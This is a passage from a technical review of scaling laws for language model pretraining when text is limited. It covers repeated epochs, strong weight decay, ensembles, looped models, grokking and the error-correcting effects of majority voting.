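However, the best loss for each model size keeps falling through the largest model in the table. That model reached 0.964 with about five times the compute of the predicted optimum, while the model nearest that optimum reached 0.999. Each cell is a single run, but this difference of 0.035 is far larger than the 0.002 to 0.004 by which Chai and Xiong's repeated runs varied. So the gains continue past the point where the fitted surface predicts they end. Chai and Xiong acknowledge that further gains would come from models larger than those in the grid, with fewer than 5 training tokens per parameter. The 2-billion-parameter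 model had only 4 billion training tokens, or 2 per parameter.

The results on overtraining left open whether compute can replace parameters without new text. The table shows that repetition can do this when the larger model was poorly trained, but can't turn the best model into a smaller one that is equally good. Training a model with 59 million parameters for 32 epochs takes about as much compute as training one with 2 billion parameters for one epoch. The small model ends with the lower loss, 1.040 against 1.054, at about a thirtieth of the size. But a single epoch is a poor way to train a model with 2 billion parameters on a billion tokens. After four epochs, that model has a lower loss than any of the smaller ones reaches after any number of passes.

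### An explicit penalty for overfitting

Lovelace and colleagues had arrived at the same quantity, z, a few months earlier. They trained hundreds of models, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens for up to 16 epochs. Their simplest law leaves repeated tokens at full value in Hoffmann's data term and adds a separate penalty:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × (R − 1) × N / U

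Each repeated token thus lowers the loss by giving the model more training and raises it by increasing overfitting. With one new constant, P, the law explained 95% of the variation among the runs with repeated data, compared with 58% for the discounted-data formula. A version with four constants explained 99%. In that version, the penalty grows as the 1.7th power of the number of extra epochs, so each further pass adds a larger penalty than the one before.

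The practical advice that follows is to stop adding epochs at some point and put the compute into a larger model, even if that means fewer epochs than before. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the models that each formula recommended for the same text and compute. They report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so that a perplexity of 20 is a loss of 3.0. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the results were:

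| Formula | Recommended model | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's, with repeats counted as fresh | 700 million parameters | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff's | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace's | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

Training a model with 700 million parameters for five epochs took half the compute and gave a perplexity of 18.5. Training the same model for ten epochs made it worse.

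Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended smaller models trained for more epochs, while Lovelace and colleagues favoured larger models. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the underlying formula, which Muennighoff's team had taken from Hoffmann's runs instead of fitting to their own. With those constants, the formula explained only 71% of the variation among Muennighoff's single-pass runs, which repeated no text. Refitting the constants raised that to 99%, and the formula then favoured larger models too.

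### One setting changes the answer

Weight decay is a penalty that keeps parameters small, which makes it harder for a model to store one-off details. Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments with ten times the standard weight decay, and P fell from 0.0231 to 0.0071, a drop of about 70%. The stronger setting makes single-pass training worse at every compute budget, so it helps only when a developer repeats the text enough.

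Its effect on the value of extra compute was large. With 250 million unique tokens, they doubled the compute from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations and trained the model that their law recommended in each case:

| Weight decay | Perplexity before | Perplexity after doubling | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.9 | 23.1 | +0.01 |
| Strong | 21.7 | 20.3 | −0.06 |

With standard weight decay, following the law meant going from 700 million parameters and five epochs to 3 billion parameters and two epochs, and the larger model was slightly worse. It also did worse on average across 19 sets of test questions, while the strongly regularised model improved. Enlarging the model still helped in Chai and Xiong's table, but it had stopped helping here, at 12 parameters per unique token. A different split of the compute might still have helped. But the first limit a developer meets seems to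 depend on the training recipe as well as on the text.

### Does the loss rise even with unlimited compute?

Both of these laws describe the loss at the end of training. In practice a developer can save copies of the model along the way and keep the best one. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, built their law around that practice and fitted the lowest held-out loss at any point in a run. In the notation used here, it is

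L = E + (L₀ − E) × h / (1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c × N^γ / U^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, about 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The three terms of h represent too small a model, too little training, and overfitting. The overfitting term leaves out the number of epochs, because a developer who keeps the best checkpoint loses nothing by training too long. It does include model size, so for any fixed text, the best achievable loss rises once the model passes a certain size, even with unlimited compute.

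If that were true of every recipe, it would seriously weaken the improvement view, but the evidence for it is weak. Bryant and Liu required in advance that an infinitely large model with limited data do no better than one that has learned nothing, so the upturn comes partly from their choice of equation. They did see it in small networks that classify handwritten digits, where about 250,000 parameters worked best for 60,000 images. In Chai and Xiong's table, though, the best loss is still falling at two parameters per unique token. Bryant and Liu's law predicted the highest-compute runs in Muennighoff's data better than Muennighoff's own formula did, but on the highest-compute runs of a repeated-text experiment of their own, with simple children's stories, its typical error was about 18%, against 8% for Muennighoff's formula.

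### How much compute the same text can absorb

The gains are large before they run out. In Chai and Xiong's table, increasing the model from 59 million to 2 billion parameters and the training from one epoch to four, on the same billion tokens, takes about 140 times the compute and lowers the loss from 1.134 to 0.964. A 511-million-parameter model that they trained once on 4 billion fresh tokens reached only 0.979. By that comparison, the data efficiency is above 4, which is hard to reconcile with even the weak size view.

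After that, extra compute under the ordinary recipe doesn't even produce a smaller model of the same ability, as it should on the size view. Once a developer has found the best model size and number of epochs for a text, more epochs make that model worse, smaller models can't match it, and at some point larger models stop helping too. The developer would do best to leave the remaining compute unused.

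Nobody knows where that point lies for a large dataset. If the billion-token results scaled up in proportion to the text, the developer with 200 billion tokens would reach Chai and Xiong's predicted optimum with about 33 times the original compute, and the equivalent of their best measured run with about 160 times. If compute grows fourfold a year, that would take between two and a half and four years. The projection is uncertain because it extrapolates to 200 times as much text, and because Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off parts of the model during training, another defence against overfitting).

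The constants also vary a good deal between laboratories. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted their one-constant law to Muennighoff's runs, P was 0.0029, about an eighth of its value for their own runs. Switching their own models to more heavily filtered web pages had changed P by only 5%, so most of the eightfold difference probably comes from how the two teams trained their models rather than from the text.

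## Larger models, stronger regularization and ensembles

The limits described in the last section came partly from the training recipe, and stronger weight decay had already raised them. Kim and colleagues went further by searching for the recipe that gave the lowest loss when training on 200 million tokens of text, regardless of compute. Their results are the best experimental evidence for the improvement view.

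### Thirty times the usual weight decay

The baseline is a standard recipe with the usual weight decay of 0.1 and the best learning rate, number of epochs and model size the team could find. It reached a loss of 3.75 with 600 million parameters and four epochs. Larger models overfitted and did worse.

The team then tuned the weight decay too, separately for each model size. They started from a reasonable guess and changed one setting at a time, for instance by doubling or halving the number of epochs. They kept any change that lowered the loss and stopped when no single change helped. The best settings were:

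| Parameters | Epochs | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 |

With these settings, every larger model beat every smaller one. The separate tuning was necessary because when the team used the smallest model's weight decay at every size, the loss no longer fell steadily as the models grew.

Such a strong penalty may help because details that occur once per pass over the text mostly fade, while training keeps renewing the patterns that recur throughout. At each training step, weight decay shrinks every parameter by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. For the largest model, at the peak learning rate of 0.001, that is 0.32% per step, compared with 0.01% at the usual setting. One pass takes about 800 steps. If nothing else changed a parameter during that time, it would keep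 92% of its value under the usual setting but only 8% under the strong one.

Kim and colleagues found that with strong weight decay, the loss fell much more slowly at first and dropped below the ordinary run's only near the end. A developer who judged the setting from short trials would probably reject it.

A separate group confirmed the effect. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model with 257 million parameters, trained repeatedly on 100 million tokens, reached a loss of 3.42 with strong weight decay, compared with 3.88 with ordinary weight decay.

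### The floor for a single model

If compute is unlimited, comparing recipes at equal compute makes little sense. Kim and colleagues compare their loss floors instead. They fitted a curve to the losses of the four tuned models, with N in billions of parameters:

L = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

The recipe's floor is therefore 3.43. This is an upper bound on L\*(U), the lowest loss any method could reach, because a better recipe may go lower.

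The exponent is three times Hoffmann's 0.34. Making the model ten times larger removes about 90% of the remaining distance to the floor, compared with a little over half in Hoffmann's formula. The model with 1.4 billion parameters is therefore already within 0.04 of the floor. The estimate is fairly safe because it extrapolates so little, but it also means that enlarging a single model beyond 1.4 billion parameters with this recipe would gain at most 0.04.

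### Several models instead of one larger model

To get below a loss of 3.43, the team trained several models of the same size on the same text, each with different random starting values and a different data order. They then averaged the models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. With K models of 300 million parameters each, the loss falls toward a floor of 3.34 as K grows, and the excess over that floor shrinks roughly as 1/K. Three such models, with 900 million parameters in total, already get below 3.43, the floor for a single model of any size.

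The best settings for a single model are not the best for the members of an ensemble. Doubling the epochs and halving the weight decay makes each model overfit slightly, and a single 300-million-parameter model then has a loss of 3.71, compared with 3.57 for the best regularised model of that size. But an ensemble of eight such models reaches 3.32, and the loss approaches 3.27 as more are added.

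Finally, the team let both the number of members and their size grow. They estimated the ensemble floor at each of the four model sizes, then fitted a second curve through those floors to find their estimated limit as model size grows, which was 3.17.

| Recipe | What grows without limit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing (best model found) | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay | Model size | 3.43 |
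| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter models | Number of models | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for ensembles | Number of models | 3.27 |
| Both combined | Number and size of models | 3.17 |

Perplexity falls from 42.5 in the top row to 23.8 in the bottom row. The size of the models in an ensemble still matters, since the loss floor for ensembles of 150-million-parameter models was above 3.43.

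In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) also found that ensembles beat larger models. On 100 million tokens, an ensemble of four models had a loss 0.16 lower than a single model twice as wide trained with the same compute. The comparison may overstate the ensemble's advantage, because all the models trained for equally long and larger models reach their lowest loss sooner. Yang and colleagues also derived the 1/K pattern in a simplified mathematical model. Averaging the models removes only the errors on which they differ, so the loss approaches a floor set by the text they share.

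Substitutes for ensembling that use less compute did not work as well. Kim and colleagues tried a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. It reached 3.577, hardly better than the 3.587 of an ordinary model with as many parameters in use. Training ten models jointly gained only 0.02 over a single model. Averaging the parameters of separately trained models, instead of their predictions, produced a model that scored close to chance on test questions. The gain seems to depend on training the models separately. An ensemble of K models also takes K times as much compute to run as one member, though distillation can recover most of the benefit in a single small model.

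### What "5.17 times" means

To convert these losses into data efficiency, Kim and colleagues also tuned the standard recipe on 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to the four results. On that curve, the standard recipe needs about 1.03 billion tokens to reach the combined recipe's loss of 3.17. The combined recipe used 200 million tokens, so its data efficiency is 5.17. For a single model with strong weight decay, the figure is 2.29.

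The standard recipe already repeats the text the best number of times, so these factors come on top of the gains from repetition, which the last section measured against a single pass.

Both figures use floors that no real model has reached. The team also reported the data efficiency of models they actually trained. The compute column below follows from the sizes and epochs, assuming that the ensemble members trained for twice as many epochs as the best single model:

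| Models trained on 200 million tokens | Operations | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| One with 600 million parameters, standard recipe | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| One with 1.4 billion, strong weight decay | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.09 |
| Five with 1.4 billion each, averaged | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 3.75 |

The first step takes nearly five times the compute and doubles the data efficiency. The next takes ten times more compute and raises data efficiency by a further 80%. The second gain is smaller, but both are far above the factor of about 1 that the weak size view predicts. For 200 million tokens, these measurements refute the strong size view without relying on a fitted curve.

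Others have achieved higher data efficiency. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a benchmark that fixes the training data at 100 million tokens, allows unlimited compute and ranks methods by loss. In March 2026, Q Labs reported that an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, totaling 18 billion parameters, matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. The ensemble was therefore ten times as data-efficient, and it had 180 parameters per training token.

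### Test questions and mathematics

Lower loss did bring better answers. Kim and colleagues chose their recipes by loss alone and ran test questions only at the end, so they could not have tuned the models to the tests. Across three sets of fairly easy questions, on science and everyday physical reasoning, the average scores were:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best model with standard weight decay | 55.3% |
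| 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay | 60.7% |
| Five models of 1.4 billion parameters | 64.4% |

The standard error is about 0.7 points, so the differences are real. During peer review, the team added four more tests and found the same ranking, but some of those tests were too hard for models this small. On Winogrande, where each question has two possible answers, scores stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing with every recipe. The experiment shows better performance on tasks that small models can partly do, but it doesn't show whether the same methods would enable harder skills.

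The mathematics experiment is closer to real practice. The team took Llama 3.2 3B, a finished base model from Meta, and trained it further on mathematical web text. They limited themselves to 4 billion of the dataset's 73 billion tokens and tested the resulting models on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, published settings | 30.6% |
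| The same, with smaller batches | 34.5% |
| The same, with four epochs | 35.8% |
| Ensemble of four such models | 40.4% |
| Ensemble of eight such models | 40.6% |
| All 73 billion tokens, one pass | 39.2% |

The team describes this as a data efficiency of 17.5. The ensembles achieved this while processing fewer tokens than the single model trained on the whole dataset. Four models, each trained for four epochs on 4 billion tokens, processed 64 billion tokens in total.

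But the factor of 17.5 probably overstates the gain from compute. The 73-billion-token run changed only the learning rate from the published settings, and smaller batches alone had added almost four points on the small dataset. A better-tuned run on the full data might well have beaten the ensemble. Most of the ensemble's lead also came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. On the harder MATH set, the scores were 23.5% and 23.4%. Strong weight decay did not help in this setting.

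### Making the recipe predictable

Developers can search for the best settings at every size when models are small, but not for a frontier model, which they can train only once. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, summarise a Q Labs paper, with Baron as first author, that describes an attempt to replace this search with formulas. The Q Labs team trained models on fixed datasets of several sizes, varying the number of parameters and epochs. For each combination, they found the best learning rate and weight decay, then fitted power laws to these values. The best weight decay rises steeply with both model size and the number of epochs.

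Earlier laws predicted that extra compute would eventually do harm because Lovelace and colleagues held weight decay constant within each fit. If weight decay increases with model size and the number of epochs, as Vegesna and colleagues recommend, larger models trained for more epochs keep improving. In tests at 16 times the compute used for fitting, their recommended settings came within 0.01 of the lowest loss.

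Their law for the loss has five terms. With R epochs and M models in the ensemble, it is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P × (R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ − F/(N^ν × U^ε × R^ρ) × (1 − 1/M)^μ

The first three terms are Hoffmann's, with repeated tokens counted in full. The fourth is an overfitting penalty like the one Lovelace and colleagues introduced. The last is the gain from ensembling, which is zero for a single model and approaches a ceiling as M grows.

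Most of their ensembles are snapshot ensembles, whose members are copies of a model saved at different points of a single training run. During the second half of the run, the learning rate rises and falls once per epoch, and the program saves a copy each time the rate reaches its lowest point. The high learning rate moves the model away from its previous solution, and the low one lets it settle into another good one. Averaging the copies' predictions lowers the loss without extra training compute, although running the ensemble still takes more compute than running one model. This version of the method comes from *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026). The law also covers ensembles of independently trained models, each with its own snapshots.

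Extrapolated to 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ operations, the law recommends about 1.75 quadrillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times the 250 billion given by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. This total includes every member of the ensemble. It probably also counts snapshots as separate models, because training 1.75 quadrillion parameters separately for just two epochs would use up the 10²⁹ operations, and the law recommends several epochs.

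This number deserves little weight as a forecast. One of the weight-decay fits that Vegesna and colleagues show uses 50 million tokens, and 5 trillion is 100,000 times as many. A test at 16 times the fitted compute can't validate an extrapolation that large. 10²⁹ operations is also about 2,700 times the compute used to train the largest Llama 3 model. The predicted direction is more believable. With a fixed amount of text, the best total number of parameters keeps rising as compute grows, whereas under the usual rule it stops at a fixed size.

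### Hiding words and reusing layers

Xu and colleagues asked whether any gain remained once weight decay was strong enough. They trained each model simultaneously on the normal text and on a copy in which a special marker replaced randomly chosen words. The model still had to predict the next token, but it could not rely as much on the exact wording. This takes more compute per training step but adds none when the model is in use.

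The gain was small but consistent. Over five random seeds at each size, the loss fell by about 0.006 with 72 million parameters and by 0.03 with 1.4 billion, from 3.347 to 3.317. Xu and colleagues estimate that this is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much data. The loss is more convincing evidence than the 10-point gain they report on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because the model trained without the masked copies scored 45%, worse than guessing, and the one trained with them scored 55%.

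Another way to use the compute is to make a model deeper without adding parameters. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and a looped model passes it through the middle layers several times. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, trained looped models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and up to 12 loops for ten epochs on 100 million tokens.

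The best number of loops was between one and two at every budget with fresh text, but with repeated text it rose from about one at the smallest budget to about seven at the largest. Enlarging the model, even with weight decay tuned at each size, took 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations to reach a loss of 3.40. Adding loops to a model of fixed size reached the same loss with 2.2 times fewer operations.

The likely reason is that overfitting depends on how many parameters a model stores rather than how many steps it computes. Chen and colleagues found that the best weight decay rose with the number of stored layers but barely changed with the number of loops. When they gave each pass its own parameters, the advantage disappeared. Loops delay overfitting but don't prevent it, and the loss eventually rose for every number of loops they tried.

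This result also gives some support to the size view, because extra compute on the same text produced a model with fewer stored parameters than an equally good ordinary model. But a looped model repeats its layers for every token it reads or writes, so its computation doesn't fall in proportion to its memory use.

### How firm the floors are

Kim and colleagues fitted curves with three constants to four points, and such a curve nearly always fits well. During peer review, they therefore ran a stricter test by training two new models, with 1.5 and 3.2 billion parameters, and comparing their losses with the existing single-model curve's predictions. The predictions were off by 0.005 and 0.008.

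The original 1.4-billion-parameter model's poor result under the standard recipe might have come from its odd shape, since it had only 16 layers while the 600-million-parameter model had 24. The new models had normal proportions and still overfitted without strong weight decay, which makes that explanation less likely.

The floor of 3.43 looks reliable, since refitting it with other random seeds moved it by at most 0.02. The floor of 3.17 is less certain, because it comes from a curve fitted to the end points of other curves, and nobody has tested it in the same way. The team advises taking the floors "with a grain of salt". At 1.6 billion tokens, the floors depend even more on extrapolation, because the largest model had less than one parameter per token and its loss was probably still well above its limit.

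Predictions for much larger datasets are much less certain. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to how their loss floors fall as the amount of text grows. Its exponent is about 0.235, and with unlimited text the loss would approach roughly 1.9. Xu and colleagues fitted a different formula, in which the benefit of a larger model depends on the amount of text. It fits Kim's measurements with about a fifth of the error of Hoffmann's formula, but for Xu's own models it gives an exponent of 0.125 and a final loss of 0.3. For a huge, strongly regularised model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the first curve gives a loss of about 2.0 and the second about 1.0. The two teams measured loss on different test sets, but at 200 million tokens their figures differ by less than 0.4. Small experiments evidently aren't enough to predict the loss at frontier scale.

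### What a fixed factor is worth

Kim and colleagues use their curves to argue that the gains will persist as the amount of data grows. The curves for all three recipes have nearly the same exponent and approach nearly the same final loss. If the exponents and final losses were exactly equal, using the better recipe would always be equivalent to having about five times as much data, whether the training set had 200 million tokens or 15 trillion.

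That supports the improvement view, but it also limits the gain. If the need for text doubles every year, as it does under Hoffmann's rule when compute grows fourfold a year, a factor of 5.17 covers the growth for about 2.4 years, and Q Labs' tenfold gain covers it for about 3.3. After that, the developer needs either new text or a new method. The best reported factor roughly doubled between September 2025 and March 2026, which gives some reason to expect new methods. But these were the first serious attempts at the problem, and the easy improvements usually come first.

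A constant-factor gain in data efficiency also lowers the loss less as the amount of training text grows. It lowers the loss by 0.58 on 200 million tokens, but by the curves of Kim and colleagues, it would lower it by only about 0.04 on 15 trillion. That would still be useful, since by Hoffmann's formula it is about the difference in loss between the Llama 3 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. By the curve from Xu and colleagues, five times the data would lower the loss by about 0.13 at that scale, three times as much.

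No experiment described here comes near that scale. The largest dataset used for training from scratch had 1.6 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of what Meta used for Llama 3. The models were also unusually large for their data. Each of the five models in the best measured ensemble had 7 parameters per training token, compared with 0.05 under the usual rule.

To keep those proportions, the developer with 200 billion tokens would have to train an ensemble of five models with 1.4 trillion parameters each for 16 epochs, using about 11,000 times its original compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, that is almost seven years away. Even the smallest model in the 200-million-token experiment corresponds to one with 150 billion parameters trained for 16 epochs, which would take 240 times the original compute. For the next tenfold increase in compute, the developer would have to rely on the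 runs with more text per parameter, where the floors are least certain.

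## What correcting errors and understanding data more deeply could mean

Kim and colleagues found that five averaged models trained on 200 million tokens match a standard model trained on 750 million, so the averaged models must have learned something from the text that a standard model misses. "Correcting errors" and "deeper understanding" are too imprecise to test as explanations of what the extra compute did, and together they cover at least three different processes. A model can override individual writers' mistakes by following what most writers say. It can find a rule behind examples that it had only memorised. It can also learn several independent cues to an answer when one would have been enough to fit the training text. Extra compute helps with some of these processes more than others.

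### Outvoting mistakes

Suppose 11 web pages give the year in which a bridge opened, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Suppose also that the wrong pages all happen to give the same wrong year. A majority vote then fails only if six or more pages are wrong:

P(error) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(11−k), for k from 6 to 11, which is 0.078

Voting reduces the error rate from 30% to about 8%. If every wrong page gave a different year, two correct pages would be enough to win, and the vote would fail only about once in 20,000 cases. If the pages had all copied one source, they would amount to a single vote and the error rate would stay at 30%.

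Voting can't correct an error in a fact that the text states only once. The only evidence against it is that it fits badly with other facts. Suppose the one page that dates a bridge gives 1923, and the only other possible year is 1932. Elsewhere in the dataset is a photo caption about a mayor and a ribbon, which is 4.5 times as likely to exist if 1932 is right. If the odds in favour of 1923 were 7:3 before considering the caption, they fall to 14:27, a probability of 34%, so a good reasoner would change the date to 1932. This requires no new text, but the model has to connect the caption with the age of the bridge. Extra compute could plausibly help more with this than with counting votes.

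Training alone doesn't make a model reject a claim because most pages contradict it. If 70% of pages give the right year, a model's average loss on that token is lowest, at 0.61, when it gives that year a probability of 70%. Giving it 99% would raise the loss to 1.39, because of the heavy penalty on the pages with the wrong year. Correcting the error therefore raises the loss, as long as the held-out text contains the error as often as the training text does. The lower losses that Kim and colleagues measured are not evidence that their models correct errors in this way.

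The vote takes place when the model answers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favours its most probable answer, and near zero the model nearly always picks that answer. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used a low temperature to get chess models that play better than the people they learned from. They trained models with 50 million parameters on Lichess games, each model only on games by players below a certain rating. The training data gave the moves and result of each game, but not the board, the rules or any judgement of a move. The team then rated the models by their play against a chess program. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

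Two conditions explain the pattern. The first is low temperature. In a simplified setting, Zhang and colleagues proved that a model can't beat the best player if it exactly reproduces the players' mixture of moves, because its expected result is the average of theirs. The second is that players make different mistakes. The stronger group's moves varied less in common positions, which may be why the third model gained nothing. The team suggests that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who blunders at random, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000.

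Lowering the temperature helped mostly by avoiding occasional blunders. It raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points in an average position, but by more than 5 in some. Zhang and colleagues call this removing noise and stress that it is not evidence of a model finding solutions that human experts couldn't. They didn't vary the compute, so the experiment shows that a model can surpass its sources, but not that more training would help it do so.

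Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found the same effect with facts. They simulated 100 writers, each of whom knew a random 20% of the facts about invented people and places and held false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on the writers' paragraphs answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1. The most common answer was usually right even though most statements were false, because the false ones rarely matched. When there were enough writers and they mostly kept to subjects they knew, a model could reach nearly perfect accuracy even though each writer knew just 1% of the facts.

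Real writers often share a misconception, and counting then favours the mistake. A more demanding form of error correction would be to prefer the truth when the count is tied. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only counted would give the correct solution half of the probability. The table shows what models trained from scratch gave it:

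| Parameters | Share for the correct solution, random errors | Share, errors from one consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% |
| 1.1 billion | 55.5% | 49.5% |
| 3.1 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% |

(The smallest model in the table had a different design and a different training set, so the first row is not strictly comparable with the others.)

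The models preferred correct solutions to random errors, but only slightly. They showed no preference when the errors followed a consistent rule, except in one experiment with an unusual false rule, a result Krestnikov could not explain. Earlier studies had reported much stronger preferences because they compared the correct answer with a single wrong one. Random errors take many forms, so even a model that only counts how often each answer appears would give any one error little probability.

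The preference for truth didn't grow between 418 million and 3.1 billion parameters, which is some evidence against the idea that larger models correct more errors. But those models trained for less than half an epoch, and longer training might change the result. A natural explanation is that random errors are harder to compress than correct solutions, since the model has to store each one separately. Krestnikov designed two experiments to confirm this, and neither did.

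### Finding the rule behind memorised examples

A pupil who has memorised half of a multiplication table may later notice how multiplication works and fill in the rest. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) observed something similar in a network with about 400,000 parameters. They trained it on half of the 9,312 possible equations for division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, as hours do on a clock. For example, 5 divided by 2 is 51, because 2 × 51 is 102, which wraps round to 5. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, with no indication that 51 comes after 50.

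Accuracy on the training equations was nearly perfect before 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-out half stayed close to chance until about 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only at about a million. At the team's usual batch size, a million steps is roughly 110,000 passes over the data. The team named this delayed generalisation grokking. The held-out loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell, so a developer who stopped training when that loss rose, as is usual, would have missed the effect.

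In grokking, more compute could also make up for less data. On a related task, about rearrangements of five objects, the network could still reach 99% accuracy with less of the table if it trained for more steps. When it had between 25% and 30% of the table, removing one percentage point lengthened training by 40% to 50%, so removing five points would lengthen it by a factor of five to eight. Weight decay more than halved the data needed, compared with most other changes the team tried. But the network failed to learn some formulas. It did not find the rule for x³ + xy² + y within 100,000 steps, even with 95% of the table.

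Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, moved closer to language by training models to combine invented facts. In their example of this reasoning, someone who knows that Barack's wife is Michelle, and that Michelle was born in 1964, can work out when Barack's wife was born. The models trained on 40,000 simple facts and about 274,000 combined ones, and were tested on completing combinations they had never seen.

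The model fitted its training set after about 14,000 steps, when it could complete at most 9% of the unseen combinations. After about 50 times as many steps, it completed nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much each solution has to store. Memorising everything means storing about 314,000 facts, while looking up one simple fact and then another requires at most two copies of each simple fact, or 80,000 in total. The model learns to memorise first, but weight decay and the training process gradually favour the solution that stores less. The switch came sooner when there were more combined facts for each simple one. With a ratio of 18 to 1, the model reached 97% on unseen combinations before it had finished fitting the training set. Enlarging the dataset at a constant ratio did not have this effect.

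This may partly explain why ordinary language models generalise without any visible delay. Grammar and common facts appear in so many combinations that, from the start, learning the rule is more efficient than memorising the examples. Grokking would then matter mostly for rules with few examples in the text.

Even after 2 million training steps, the model could not combine simple facts that had never appeared as part of a combination during training. Wang and colleagues found that the model looks up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers. They also found that it stores a second copy of a fact in the upper layers only if training required looking it up there. Sharing parameters between layers helped. The model did not have this problem with comparisons, such as which of two people is older, because it can look up both ages at the same time.

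Abreu and colleagues found that pretrained models can struggle to combine facts. They trained a billion-parameter model on the writings of simulated specialists, then asked questions that required one fact from each of two specialists. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for simple guessing shortcuts. In preliminary tests, larger models did little better. Accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step, which is one reason developers train on generated reasoning.

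In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) provide the main evidence of grokking in real pretraining. They examined ten saved copies of OLMoE, an openly released mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, from different points in its training. They grouped training samples by when the model's loss on them became low and stable, then matched each group with similar test questions in mathematics, programming and other subjects. Test accuracy jumped some time after the loss settled, and the delay was longer for harder material. During this delay, the model also began to send different texts through more similar sequences of sub-networks, as one would expect if it were replacing separate memories with shared methods.

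This is much weaker evidence than the toy experiments provide. OLMoE trained on its text about once, so it was still seeing new text during the delay, and that text may have caused the improvement. The selection of questions also favours the result, because the team focused on questions that the model eventually answered correctly and grouped them by when its answers became reliable. Each group's accuracy was therefore bound to rise at about that point. The changes in the sub-networks don't depend on this selection, but they could also come from the new text.

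No one has yet shown grokking in large language models trained repeatedly on the same text. The repetition experiments can't rule it out, because they stopped after a few dozen passes. Chai and Xiong's model with 472 million parameters had not finished memorising its text after 32 passes. If grokking took 50 times as many passes, the developer training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens would need 1,600 passes and 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about half the compute Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model, so a leading laboratory could run the experiment. But the factor of 50 comes from experiments on invented facts, and there is no strong reason to expect it to hold for web text.

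### Several cues to the same answer

Averaging several models trained on the same text lowers the loss more than training a single larger one. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) proposes that a similar effect in image classifiers comes from "multi-view" structure in the data, meaning that the data offer several separate cues, each sufficient to identify the answer.

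Suppose a network can recognise cars by their wheels or their headlights. In the training pictures, 80% show both, 10% show only the wheels and 10% show only the headlights. Depending on its random starting values, the network learns one cue first, say the wheels. It then classifies 90% of the training pictures correctly, and since those pictures no longer produce errors, it stops learning from them and doesn't pick up the headlights. It can get the remaining 10% right by memorising accidental details such as a patch of sky. Its training accuracy is then perfect, but it fails on new pictures that show only headlights.

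A second network with different starting values may have learned to recognize the headlights. If each network learns one of the two cues at random, the chance that ten networks all miss the headlights is 1 in 1,024. A network that hasn't learned the right cue favors its answer only weakly, so a network that strongly favors an answer can determine the result when their outputs are averaged. Allen-Zhu and Li proved a version of this for a simplified two-layer network. In their setting, a single network fits the training data perfectly but still makes errors on new data, and an ensemble makes at most about a fiftieth as many. They also proved that a single network can learn the missing cues by imitating the ensemble's outputs, which is the basis for distilling an ensemble.

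Their experiments with real networks support the theory. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, they compared several ways of using ten copies of the same network:

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network (average of ten) | 71.7% |
| Ten networks trained separately, then averaged | 76.9% |
| Ten networks trained together as one large network | 68.9% |
| One network trained to imitate the ensemble | 73.7% |

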